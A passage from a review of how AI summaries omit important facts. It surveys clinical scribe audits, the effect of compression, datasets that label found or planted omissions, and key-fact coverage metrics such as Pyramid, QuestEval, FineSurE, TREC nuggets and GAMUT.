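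Under the strict standard, the reviewing models upheld 24.6% of the candidates for invented content but only 6.1% of those for missing facts. They could check for an invention by searching the transcript, but they could dismiss an omission by arguing that the note did not need the fact. A second look at 40 dismissed omissions found that about two thirds had been dismissed on judgements of this kind. In another quarter, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, though not necessarily where a clinician would look for it. If the models had upheld omissions as often as inventions, there would have been more than 300 omissions, making them the largest class. The 23.1% figure is therefore weak evidence that the scribes of 2026 omit less than earlier ones.

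Two clinicians also reviewed 13 candidate errors that the models had rated important and then dismissed, and they judged all 13 to be genuine. This suggests that the strict count is too low, although the clinicians saw these candidates mixed with verified errors and accepted 45 of the 46 items in total. In a separate session, one of the two clinicians reviewed ten other omissions that the models had dismissed, gave a verdict on eight, and agreed with the models on all eight.

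How reviewers find omissions also matters. Biro and colleagues note that a doctor has to remember the visit to notice an omission, while an added or wrong statement is visible in the note. Fox and colleagues compare their rate of 15.4% of notes with a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, in which physicians checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported an accidental omission in 18%. The two figures are close, but Taylor's comes from doctors relying partly on memory and Fox's from a panel of models told to reject whatever they could. Both methods probably undercount omissions.

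Lin and colleagues instead had two clinicians judge possible omissions in Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 hospital stays, with up to ten candidates per summary from each of two detectors. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary among the candidates from OmitEHR, and 3.32 among those from a language model that rated the importance of every sentence. Both averages come from the same summaries, so the difference is due entirely to the detectors. Even the higher average is not a full count, because of the ten-candidate limit. It may also include some false omissions, since only one clinician had to agree and each candidate came with a short explanation written by a language model.

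The summarizer's instructions also have a large effect. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 versions of their system, each on 25 consultations. One version first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them, and the doctors found 235 omissions in its notes. They found 84 in the notes from a version that was given a detailed template and asked to include all important negative findings. Kernberg and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 little more than the name of a standard note format, which may help explain why they found so many errors.

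Clinicians' notes also leave out many facts, so a high omission count for an AI summary does not imply that a human would have done better. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues audited 53 reference notes that clinicians had written for mock consultations and counted 574 missing facts of all degrees of importance, or nearly 11 per note. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of four omissions per human-written note, so counts for human notes depend on the reviewer just as much as counts for AI notes do. Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, compared AI-written and doctor-written discharge summaries for 401 newborns in intensive care in India. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI summaries scored 0.91 for completeness and the doctors' summaries 0.67. The comparison probably favours the AI, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote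 the AI summaries and graded the two sets, and the developers had revised its instructions over 15 rounds in response to omissions.

### The effect of compression

The more a summary condenses its source, the less room it has for important content. A two-sentence summary of the bridge memo, with one fact per sentence, has to drop at least one of the three key facts, however good the summarizer is. Condensing doesn't force a summary to be unfaithful in the same way, because each sentence can be correct no matter how long the source is.

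*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on flagging likely errors for clinicians to review, gives omission figures for five collections of documents. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters wrote all the summaries. GPT-5 then used a human reference summary as a guide to decide which source sentences a good summary should retain, and checked which of those the model's summary covered. An omission is an important source sentence that the summary doesn't cover.

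| Dataset | Source | Average length in sentences | Compression | Omitted, share of source sentences | Hallucinated, share of summary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Findings from chest X-rays | 7.9 | 1.6 times | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| ACI-Bench | Consultations | 52.0 | 1.8 times | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| MIMIC-BHC | Notes from hospital stays | 115.3 | 6.7 times | 48.6% | 6.1% |
| Priv-DS | Sets of notes for discharge summaries | 358.5 | 10.0 times | 61.0% | 8.5% |
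| SumPubMed | Biomedical articles | 169.3 | 12.9 times | 43.5% | 4.4% |

The omission rate is about 10% for the two lightly compressed collections and above 40% for the other three, while the hallucination rate stays between 4.4% and 8.5%. The omission rate is a percentage of source sentences and the hallucination rate is a percentage of summary sentences, so their ratio again understates the gap. For Priv-DS, an omission rate of 61.0% on a 358-sentence record means about 219 missing sentences, while a hallucination rate of 8.5% on a summary of about 36 sentences means about 3 unsupported ones.

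It is hard to believe that a 36-sentence summary should have covered another 219, so GPT-5 seems to have labeled too much content as important. In the 5,000 hospital stays that Lin and colleagues used to train OmitEHR, clinicians' own summaries reflected only about 36% of the source sentences, directly or indirectly. Repetition may also inflate the number, because hospital notes often restate the same fact day after day, and each restatement can count as a separate omission if the summary lacks that fact. However, in the two collections where Bedi and colleagues checked, GPT-5's omission labels agreed with clinicians' labels nearly as well as the clinicians' labels agreed with each other. They did not check this for Priv-DS.

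The biomedical articles were compressed the most but had a lower omission rate than either set of hospital notes, so compression alone does not explain the differences in the table. An article has a single argument and usually states its main results more than once, so it may be easier to condense than a set of notes by different people. The five collections also differ in subject, length and layout, so summarizing the same documents at several lengths would better isolate the effect of compression.

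Other audits give mixed evidence on whether greater compression leads to more errors. Kernberg and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4's notes were less accurate for longer transcripts and for cases with more facts to record. Draper and colleagues found no significant link between the length of an AI scribe's summary and its number of errors. Each scribe they tested tended to write summaries of about the same length whether the consultation lasted 5 minutes or 11, so it compressed long consultations more. A headache consultation of about 5 minutes had the fewest errors, which is consistent with an effect of compression, but Draper and colleagues suggest that the clinician's clear diagnosis and treatment plan may have made it easier to summarize.

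The biomedical articles are also the only material in these audits that does not come from real or simulated patient care. Omission rates for contracts, meetings or news reports could be quite different. Clinical notes customarily cover certain items, such as allergies, medicines and examination findings, so reviewers can check whether a summary includes them. Meeting minutes have no such standard list, so reviewers could disagree more about what a summary should have included, and therefore about how many omissions it had.

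## Which datasets label omissions, and how were they made?

To test whether a checker notices omissions, researchers need summaries whose omissions they already know. They can collect model-written summaries and mark what each one left out, or delete a fact from a sound summary.

Omissions found in model-written summaries show what models leave out and how often. But someone has to decide what belonged in each summary, and nobody can be sure that the resulting list is complete. When researchers plant an omission by deleting a fact, they know what is missing and have two versions of a text that are otherwise identical. If a judge gives both versions the same score, the missing fact did not affect the score. Planted omissions cannot show how often models leave things out, though, and the facts researchers delete may be unlike the facts models drop.

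### Omissions that models really made

Zou, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, built the OLDS dataset from five existing collections: online chats, everyday conversations, email threads, meetings and customer service exchanges. It contains about 35,000 dialogues, each with a human reference summary, and about 359,000 summaries written by six models. The model-written summaries were too many to label by hand, so a program found the omissions by comparing each one with the reference.

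The program picks out the utterances (single turns of a dialogue) whose words best match the reference summary, then does the same for the model's summary. An utterance picked for the reference but not for the model's summary counts as an omission. Two summaries can also use different information from the same utterance, so the program lists the words that each utterance shares with the reference, ignoring common ones such as "the". If the model's summary lacks any of these words, the utterance also counts as an omission. If several utterances have exactly the same missing words, the program keeps only the earliest.

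In one chat, Adam and Karen worry that May is depressed, and Karen offers to call a psychologist friend. According to the model's summary, May is depressed and Karen will call her friend for advice. The program labels two utterances as omissions because the summary leaves out Adam, the word "worried" and the friend's profession.

The labels also give each summary an omission rate:

omission rate = reference words missing from the summary ÷ all reference words

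A reference word here is a word that appears in both the reference summary and one of the selected utterances. If the reference summary of the bridge memo consists of the three key facts, and each fact in the memo counts as an utterance, removing common words leaves 13 reference words: four about cars (bridge, stay, open, cars), three about the crack (load-bearing, girder, crack) and six about the weight limit (10-tonne, weight, limit, applies, repair, complete). Summary B lacks nine of them, so its omission rate is 69%. Summary C lacks only "10-tonne", so its rate is 8%.

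The omission rate therefore detects the omission in Summary B, which had perfect faithfulness. But 8% is low for an omission that would lead the driver of a 15-tonne truck to cross the bridge. The rate is low because the formula counts "10-tonne" the same as "applies". The formula also penalizes rewording. "Nothing heavier than ten tonnes may cross" shares none of the six words about the weight limit, so the formula would count the limit as omitted from a summary that included that sentence.

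Zou and colleagues asked three people to check the program's labels for 1,000 summaries against the reference summaries, and they accepted 95.4% on average. This shows that the program follows the reference well, but not that the reference contains the right facts. The email collection, for example, has two human summaries of each thread, one of under 30 words and one of under 100, and the researchers used the short one. With the long one, the same model summaries would probably have had many more omissions.

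Even the better models left something out in at least 70% of their summaries, and the share was almost 90% in the meeting and customer service collections. A summary counts even if it is missing only one word, so these figures are much higher than the share a reader would complain about. The omissions were spread evenly through the dialogues, so a model could not avoid them just by giving more weight to the beginning or the end.

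The researchers also compared the omission rate with older metrics that score a summary by its similarity to a reference. ROUGE and BLEU count shared words and phrases, BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning, and BLEURT is a model trained to predict quality scores. All the correlations were negative, as expected, and ranged from −0.23 to −0.57 across the five collections. Some correlation was inevitable because the omission rate and the metrics all use the same reference. But the correlations were only moderate, so a summary can score well on an older metric and still omit a good deal. The weakest correlation overall was with BLEU, which mainly measures precision and so, like faithfulness scores, can miss omissions.

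To test whether the labels help repair summaries, Zou and colleagues gave a second model the flawed summary and the dialogue, with the omitted utterances grouped separately. The repaired summaries scored clearly higher than those from a model given the same material without the grouping. On two of the collections, a small model's repaired summaries were better than a much larger model's original ones. These gains are an upper limit, because the labels come from the reference summary and so give the second model a strong hint about its contents. When the researchers added errors to the labels, wrongly marking an utterance as omitted did more damage than failing to mark one that was.

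All six summarizers date from 2020 or earlier, which may matter to anyone using OLDS to test a detector today. The best detector the researchers trained on the chats had an F1 score of 55.9 on summaries from the weakest summarizer and 38.4 on summaries from BART-large, one of the strongest. Part of the difference may be that weak summaries contain more omissions. But stronger summarizers probably also include the obvious facts, so the facts they omit are less obvious.

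Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) built *FABLES* without reference summaries. They hired 14 people who had already read one or more novels from 2023 or 2024 for pleasure. The novels had to be recent because models have probably seen summaries of older ones in training. Five models summarized each of the 26 books, and someone who had read the book checked every claim in its summaries and wrote a general comment on each summary. The work cost $5,200, or $40 per summary.

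The researchers then sorted the comments and found five kinds of omission: characters, events, details, relationships and themes. Depending on the model, between 33.3% and 65.4% of summaries left out events, and between 16.7% and 38.5% left out details. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left out a crucial character in 23.1% of their summaries.

| Model | Claims that readers rated faithful | Summaries that readers criticized for omissions |
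|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 65.4% |

Claude 3 Opus did best on both faithfulness and omissions, but the other four models rank differently on each. Mixtral had the lowest faithfulness but drew no more complaints about omissions than GPT-4. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were almost equally faithful, yet readers criticized GPT-4 Turbo's summaries for omissions more often. That difference is only four of the 26 summaries per model, so the order of the middle models could easily change with other books.

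A summary of about 600 tokens condenses a novel of this length roughly 200 times, so it must leave out nearly everything. The readers criticized the choice of content. Claude 3 Opus, for example, gave too much space to the ending in at least a fifth of its summaries, at the expense of the beginning. The comments do not list every omission, so each summary is labeled only yes or no for each kind of omission. A summary that lacks one theme gets the same label as one that lacks several, and gaps the reader did not mention are not counted. FABLES is therefore useful for studying which kinds of things models leave out of stories, but it is a poor test of whether a detector can find a particular missing fact.

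*What's Wrong?* (2024) describes a smaller set of 200 meeting summaries. People labelled 169 machine-written ones for nine types of error, and the other 31 contain no errors and serve to catch detectors that flag everything. A follow-up, *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024), distinguishes a total omission, where a relevant topic never appears, from a partial one, where the summary mentions the topic without the detail that matters. The labellers' agreement on omissions was 0.832, compared with 0.725 on poor language, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With a written definition, people can apparently agree quite well that a summary lacks something significant, though agreeing on a full list of what is missing is harder.

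### The trouble with human summaries as an answer key

Labels like those in OLDS assume that the reference summary is correct and omits nothing important. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested this assumption for clinical notes before building their own benchmark. They had a language model compare 98 clinician-written notes from simulated consultations, 53 from a British collection and 45 from an American one, with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient. The British notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies and the American notes 7.1.

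Of the 886 material discrepancies, 495 (56%) were missing facts. The rest were errors, statements that the transcript did not support, and cases where the note stated something with more certainty than the doctor had expressed. In one case a doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

An error in the reference summary can distort labels in two ways. If the reference for the bridge memo left out the weight limit, a program that compares summaries with the reference would not flag the same omission in another summary. If the reference gave the limit as 20 tonnes by mistake, the program would mark Summary A, which has the correct limit, as missing information.

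The 98 out of 98 figure is less informative than it looks, because a strict enough reader can find fault with almost any note. The auditor was a single language model with strict instructions, and the British notes are deliberately terse, so they omit more facts. Clinicians also have good reasons to leave things out. The number of discrepancies per note is better evidence. Even if only one in five of those discrepancies were real, the notes in both collections would average more than one material discrepancy each.

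Human summaries can still be a useful guide to what matters if there are enough of them. Lin and colleagues trained their detector, OmitEHR, on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models came into wide use. GPT-5-mini compared 2.9 million sentences from the patients' notes with these summaries and labelled each one as directly included, indirectly related or unrelated.

If one clinician forgot a fact, others with similar patients probably included it, so individual lapses do less harm than they would in a single reference summary. The detector would still score a fact as unimportant if clinicians habitually leave it out. The labels are also rough. Two clinicians who labelled 300 of the sentences agreed with each other at 0.647, again on a scale where chance gives 0, but with GPT-5-mini at only 0.454 and 0.414. The code is public, but other researchers cannot check the labels because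 the notes are confidential.

### Omissions that researchers plant

Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, made a French dataset of summaries with planted omissions. Privacy law kept them from using real patient records, so they altered 50 anonymized reports and had GPT-4 write 15 variants of each. They discarded the shortest variants, which left 674 invented reports averaging 353 words. GPT-4 then summarized each report twice, once from the full text and once after the researchers had randomly removed about half of its sentences. This produced 1,348 pairs of a report and a summary, half of them with omissions.

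Because GPT-4 wrote both summaries in the normal way, the incomplete ones read naturally, with no visible cuts. Two surgeons checked 90 of the pairs without seeing the labels, and their verdicts matched the labels 95% of the time. The surgeons could hardly tell the invented reports from real ones.

The main weakness is that removing half of a report creates a crude error. The researchers had found that removing a smaller portion often led to a trivial omission or none at all, which would have made the labels unreliable. But a detector that can identify when half of a patient's history is missing may not detect the omission of a single allergy. The labels also apply to whole summaries, so they can't be used to check whether a detector found the right omission.

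The benchmark by Fox and colleagues, called OmissionBench, consists of clinical notes that each lack one known fact. Its transcripts come from the British and American collections and from consultations that the researchers wrote themselves. For the two public collections, the work had five steps:

1. **Fact sheet.** A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that a complete note must contain, each with a short quotation as evidence. Three further checks by models look for unsupported facts, for trivia and gaps, and for information that could not have come from the transcript.
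2. **Repaired note.** A model corrects the clinician's original note against the transcript and the fact sheet, changing as little as possible. The British notes needed 18.7 edits on average and the American notes 15.7.
3. **Map.** One model finds every place where the repaired note states a given fact, and a model from a different family checks the result.
4. **Removal.** The researchers' software deletes the fact, either everywhere or only in its main location, and tidies the grammar where necessary.
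5. **Verification.** Models from two families check that the deletion worked, that no other fact disappeared and that the note still reads naturally. A further call settles disagreements.

The researchers already had lists of facts for the consultations they had written, so they could test the model's fact sheets against them. Without seeing those lists, the model recovered 646 of 650 facts. It did worse on real recordings. With the first version of the instructions, 19 of the 57 British consultations had fact sheets too flawed to use, partly because the model stated garbled speech recognition output as fact. After several corrections to the process, the researchers had to drop only four consultations. The model's sheets were also much longer than the human ones, with 42.4 required facts per consultation against 24.1, so the researchers built the benchmark only from facts that another pass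 classed as core.

Removing a fact completely was difficult. Of 126 attempts, 55 (44%) failed verification, some for more than one reason. In 29 of the failures the fact was still present in some form, and in 28 the note no longer read naturally. In 18 the deletion had also removed another fact, and in 15 some of the deleted text was not about the chosen fact.

Many of these failures occurred because clinical notes repeat facts. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in the repaired notes appeared in more than one place, and the share was above half for critical details that a scribe could plausibly get wrong. For example, a doctor may record a symptom in the patient's history and mention it again when explaining the diagnosis. Part of the failure rate also comes from the researchers' choice of targets. Some targets combined several facts, such as a patient's whole medical and surgical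 history, so there was no single statement to delete.

The researchers left the failed pairs out of the benchmark. A dataset made only of complete removals would therefore over-represent facts that a note states only once, although important facts often appear twice. To avoid this, they also built pairs in which a trace of the fact remains. A fragment trace is an incomplete mention. For example, if "10-tonne" is deleted from the sentence about the bridge's weight limit, the reader still learns that there is a limit but not what it is. A restatement trace is a second full mention elsewhere. If an inspection report described the cracked girder under both "Condition" and "Advice", deleting the first description would leave the second.

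OmissionBench has 500 pairs from 117 consultations. In 298 of them the flawed note lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered statement. These 202 controls show whether a judge that misses omissions can detect errors of any kind. The main evaluation set contains 293 of the omission pairs, graded by how much of the fact survives and by how serious its loss would be:

| What survives of the fact | Critical | Supporting | Peripheral | Total |
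|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 36 | 29 | 150 |
| A fragment | 44 | 34 | 8 | 86 |
| A full restatement | 22 | 33 | 2 | 57 |
| Total | 151 | 103 | 39 | 293 |

Each pair contains a single planted error, while real notes often have several. In notes from commercial scribes, the researchers' own detector flagged an average of 2.0 facts as missing, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check. All 202 controls come from an earlier version of the benchmark, while most of the omission pairs are new, so a difference between the two groups could partly reflect how the researchers built them.

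Models did most of the checking, and a physician who is one of the authors reviewed samples, but no clinician from outside the team has labelled the omissions. The authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and they recommend a detector they designed, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that ordinary judges miss omissions. They have published the pairs, the prompts and the judges' verdicts, so others can check the results.

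Karkehabadi and colleagues used fixed rules instead of a language model to plant omissions in meeting summaries. In most of their 80 pairs, the missing detail is a quantity, a qualification or the reason for a decision. Such omissions are easy to overlook when the summary otherwise reads well.

| Dataset | Text | Found or planted | Who labelled | Size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Chats, emails, meetings, customer service | Found | A program, using human reference summaries | About 359,000 summaries | Inherits the reference's choices and penalizes rewording |
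| Kim and colleagues | Novels | Found | People who had read the books | 130 summaries | Does not list every omission |
| *What's Wrong?* | Meetings | Found | People | 200 summaries | Small, with summaries from older models |
| Lin and colleagues | Hospital notes | Found | GPT-5-mini, using clinicians' summaries | 5,000 hospital stays | Labels what clinicians included, and the notes are confidential |
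| Oukelmoun and colleagues | Invented French medical reports | Planted | Known from the deletion; surgeons checked 90 pairs | 1,348 summaries | Removes about half of the report |
| Fox and colleagues | Notes of simulated consultations | Planted | Known from the deletion; models verified it | 298 omission pairs and 202 controls | No outside clinician has labelled the omissions |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues | Meetings | Planted | Known from the deletion; fixed rules | 80 pairs | Small, with only a few types of fact |

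## How do checks against a list of key facts work?

Several of these datasets start from a list of what a good summary should contain, such as the fact sheets that Fox and colleagues made for each consultation. A checker can use this kind of list to score any new summary. It makes the list of key facts, tests whether the summary contains each one, and combines the verdicts into a score. The simplest score is coverage, the share of the listed facts that the summary contains. With the three key facts of the bridge memo as the list, summary A scores 3 ÷ 3, summary C 2 ÷ 3, and summary B, which had a perfect faithfulness score, only 1 ÷ 3.

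Most methods follow these three steps, but they make different choices at each one, and some choices change the order in which summaries rank.

### Making the list

Many methods take the facts from a reference summary. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) did this in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* to build RoSE, a benchmark based on news articles and chat conversations. The researchers themselves wrote the "atomic content units", each with one basic fact and the few words it needs to make sense alone. A typical 55-word news summary produced about 11 units. The researchers acknowledge that an atomic fact may be impossible to define in practice, so two people can split the same sentence differently.

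Splitting a key fact into several implicitly makes it count for more in the score. The bridge's weight limit can be listed as one fact or as three (a weight limit applies, it is 10 tonnes, and it lasts until the repair is complete). Suppose one summary leaves out only the crack and another leaves out only the weight limit. With a list of three facts, both score 2 ÷ 3. If the limit is split, the list has five facts, and the summary without the crack scores 4 ÷ 5 while the one without the limit scores 2 ÷ 5. Summary C would rise from 2 ÷ 3 to 4 ÷ 5, because only its figure is wrong. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues argue that differences between list writers should not favour any summary, since every summary is checked against the same list. That may hold on average over hundreds of articles, but it does not hold for a single memo.

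Other methods take the facts from the source. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, use a language model to split documents into single statements, so that "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and *1984*" becomes two. The model also replaces words such as "he" with names and discards statements that do not bear on the reader's question. (A much simpler prompt that just requests the missing facts also did surprisingly well in their tests.)

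The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organizes, began grading answers against lists of facts in 2003. Its assessors call each fact a "nugget". They label it "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is useful but not essential. In the 2024 contest, systems searched a large collection of web pages and wrote answers of up to 400 words. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, used that contest to compare ways of making the list. Assessors needed about 2.5 hours per question to write a list from scratch and about an hour to edit a draft by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also made lists alone. It read the relevant passages in turn and updated a list of up to 30 facts, and the researchers kept the top 20. These lists averaged about 18 facts, compared with about 14 on the lists that assessors wrote or edited,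 and GPT-4o labelled a larger share of its facts vital.

A list of key facts can itself be incomplete. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) collected 2,025 summaries of nine kinds of text, from news to meetings. GPT-4 Turbo generated the key facts, and three other models were used to filter out any that most of them rejected. People then checked whether each remaining fact was important, correct and relevant, and kept 2,509 of 2,673. This procedure removes bad facts but does not add missing ones, so the list can have the same gaps as a flawed reference summary. In principle, TREC's assessors avoid this problem because they can add facts to the draft.

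### Testing whether the summary contains each fact

A summary rarely repeats the wording of the list, and a score based on shared words, like the omission rate of Zou and colleagues, penalizes rewording. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, get around this with questions. These resemble QAFactEval's but come from the source instead of the summary. One model writes them, and a second estimates whether the summary answers each one:

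QuestEval recall = sum of (importance of question × chance that the summary answers it) ÷ sum of the importance of all questions

The importance of a question comes from a third model, which has learned to predict whether a human summary would answer it.

This handles rewording but gives credit for wrong answers. Summary C wrongly answers "What weight limit applies until the repair is complete?" with 20 tonnes, but it earns as much recall as summary A, which answers correctly. Only the other half of QuestEval, which takes its questions from the summary and compares the answers, would lower summary C's score. *QuestEval* dates from 2021, but *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarization system for languages with few resources, still uses it as one of its evaluation methods.

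Newer checkers usually give a language model the list of key facts and the summary together. In FineSurE, the model says whether the summary contains each key fact and, if so, gives the numbers of the sentences that contain it. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers on news summaries agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with one another (0.65 versus 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement).

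People find the matching easier when the facts are small. The crowd workers who matched RoSE's atomic units had an agreement score of 0.75. Matching is harder with long or technical material. In Lee and colleagues' study, agreement was 0.80 for lifestyle articles, 0.61 for news and 0.41 for medical papers.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about half-stated facts, such as a weight limit without its figure. TREC's 2024 assessors could mark a fact as supported, partly supported or not supported. When they and GPT-4o judged the same answers against the same edited lists, the assessors marked 35.6% of facts as supported and 6.6% as partly supported, while GPT-4o marked 27.2% as supported and 18.7% as partly supported. If only full support earns credit, GPT-4o's scores are about a quarter lower. Pradeep and colleagues caution that another model or prompt might behave differently.

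A checker could avoid half-stated facts by splitting them further, but this also changes how much each topic counts. For example, splitting the weight limit into three facts would make matching easier, but the limit would then count for more than the crack.

### Combining the verdicts

Plain coverage counts all listed facts equally, so it works best with a short list of facts that all matter. The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, handles longer lists by weighting the facts. Several people summarize the same source, and a fact gets one point for each of their summaries that contains it. The facts usually form a pyramid, with a few at the top that every writer included and many at the bottom that only one included.

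Pyramid score = points for the facts in the summary ÷ highest number of points possible with the same number of facts

Suppose four people summarize the bridge memo. All four mention the crack and that cars are allowed, and three mention the weight limit. The inspection date, the road surface, the drains and the handrail each appear in one summary, and nobody mentions that the bridge dates from 1974. Each fact is worth one point per summary that includes it, so the three key facts are worth 4, 4 and 3 points, four of the minor facts are worth 1 point each, and the fifth is worth nothing. A summary with four facts can earn at most 4 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 12 points.

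| Summary | Points | Pyramid score | Plain coverage of the three key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 12 | 12 ÷ 12 = 1.00 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00 |
| B | 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 7 ÷ 12 = 0.58 | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 |
| C | 4 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 9 | 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |

Both scores rank the summaries in the same order. Summary B does better on the Pyramid score because its three minor facts still earn a point each. If summary A mentioned the drains instead of the weight limit, its Pyramid score would still be 10 ÷ 12, so an average can stay high even when a summary omits a critical fact.

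The method needs several human summaries of every source, which is expensive, and counting how many writers include a fact is only one way to decide how much it matters. RoSE has a single reference summary per article and gives every unit the same weight. TREC uses only its two labels. Its main score in 2024 was the share of vital facts on the list that an answer fully supported.

### How well the scores agree with people

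These scores are much more dependable for ranking systems than for judging individual texts. In the 2024 TREC comparison, Pradeep and colleagues ranked submissions once with GPT-4o writing the lists and doing the matching, and once with assessors editing the lists and doing all the matching. The rank correlation was 0.887, so roughly 94% of pairs of submissions came out in the same order. When assessors wrote the lists from scratch, the correlation was lower, at 0.727 or about 86% of pairs, but that comparison covered only 20 questions.

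For answers to a single question, the fully automatic scores had an average correlation of just 0.490 with those of the assessors who edited the lists, which means the two put about three in four pairs of answers in the same order. Mistakes on individual answers largely cancel out in an average over many questions. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the fully automatic method is inadequate for finding out what went wrong in a particular answer, which is what someone looking for an omission needs to know.

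The list seems to cause more of this trouble than the matching. When GPT-4o used the edited lists and did only the matching, the average correlation for a single question rose from 0.490 to 0.662. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern with FineSurE, whose completeness scores for individual news summaries correlated with human scores at 0.688 with human lists and at 0.571 with lists made by GPT-4. Part of this advantage arises because the human scores came from the same human lists. Even so, the results show that two reasonable lists can give the same text noticeably different scores. Newer models may match facts more accurately, but that would not settle which facts belong on the list.

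A list still helps. G-Eval, in which GPT-4 grades a summary as a whole, reached a correlation of only 0.314 on the same news summaries, although Song and colleagues had to use its coherence grade in place of one for completeness. GPT-4 Turbo did better with a prompt that Lee and colleagues adapted to completeness. Its correlations ranged from 0.32 for booking conversations to 0.68 for science fiction stories.

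Earlier automatic methods did worse. QuestEval's combined score correlated at 0.392 with human ratings of content relevance. Its learned importance weights helped little, since equal weights gave 0.375. The word-overlap metric ROUGE-1 reached 0.356 with eleven reference summaries per article but only 0.189 with one. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) automated the two steps of RoSE and also trained a model to estimate the final score directly. When Lee and colleagues tested the direct version on eight kinds of text, its correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.06 to 0.43.

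TREC continued to use nuggets in 2025, with longer questions. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 105 questions, each two or three sentences long, and more than 150 submissions. Language models broke each question into smaller ones and labelled them vital or okay, and people reviewed the result. The evaluators then linked each nugget to one of the smaller questions, so they could see which part of the request an answer neglected. They separately checked whether the cited documents supported each sentence.

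### GAMUT

A flat list of facts doesn't suit some questions. If someone asks which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, a good answer names several, but no particular dish is essential. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMUT, a benchmark built at Meta that allows for this. It tests how completely a model answers 1,813 questions about photographs, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it. Most of the photographs were taken with smart glasses.

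For each question, Gemini 3.1 Pro researched the subject on the web and drafted a rubric, a structured description of a complete answer. Trained people then revised it. A rubric can contain single facts, lists that an answer must give in full, lists from which a few items are enough, ordered steps of a process, and relationships between things. Each item is also rated by importance as "Answer-Critical", "Valuable" or "Context". All but 2% of the questions needed more than single facts.

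Fixed rules then turn the rubric into yes/no checks, about 15 per question. For example, a critical list of seven acceptable dishes becomes one critical check that the answer names at least two, plus a check one level lower for each of the seven dishes. A process becomes a check for each step and another for their order. The language-model judge therefore only answers narrow questions, which judges do more consistently than weighing the structure of a whole answer.

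The judge can mark a check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted, and a contradiction costs more than an omission:

level score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

The final score gives the critical level a weight of 0.6, the valuable level 0.3 and the context level 0.1, and can range from −100% to 100%.

If the three key facts of the bridge memo were critical checks, summary A would score 3 ÷ 3 = 1 at that level and summary B would score 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33. Summary C meets two checks and contradicts one, so it would score (2 − 2) ÷ (2 + 2) = 0. Summary C would therefore rank below summary B, whereas coverage and the Pyramid method rank it above. Ranking C below B may be better for the operator of a 15-tonne truck, but it is wrong for the operator of a 40-tonne truck.

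Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score of the 14 models tested, at 58.7%. It met 55.2% of the checks, partly met 11.5%, missed 29.2% and contradicted 4.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest, 2.6%, but missed 38.6% and came third with 53.1%. Every model missed more checks than it contradicted. Models missed some content because they did not recognize what was in the photograph. A model that cannot identify a dish, for example, is unlikely to list its ingredients. When the researchers named the subject in the question and removed the photograph, Gemini's score rose to 73.7%.

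Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge. Claude Opus 4.8, as a second judge, ranked all 14 models in the same order and scored them within two points of Gemini's scores, so the ranking does not seem to depend on Gemini favouring its own answers. But this agreement between two models does not show that people would agree with them. It also does not rule out that Gemini gained an advantage from drafting the rubrics, which might lean towards facts it tends to include.

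### Why coverage needs a limit on length

A summary that copies the entire bridge memo gets full marks for coverage, 3 ÷ 3. It also gets a perfect Pyramid score, because its eight facts are worth 15 points and no eight facts could be worth more. But a summary that says only "The bridge may stay open to cars" gets a perfect Pyramid score too, 4 ÷ 4. The Pyramid formula is reliable only if all the summaries are about the same length. Evaluation campaigns of that period, such as the Document Understanding Conferences, set a maximum length.

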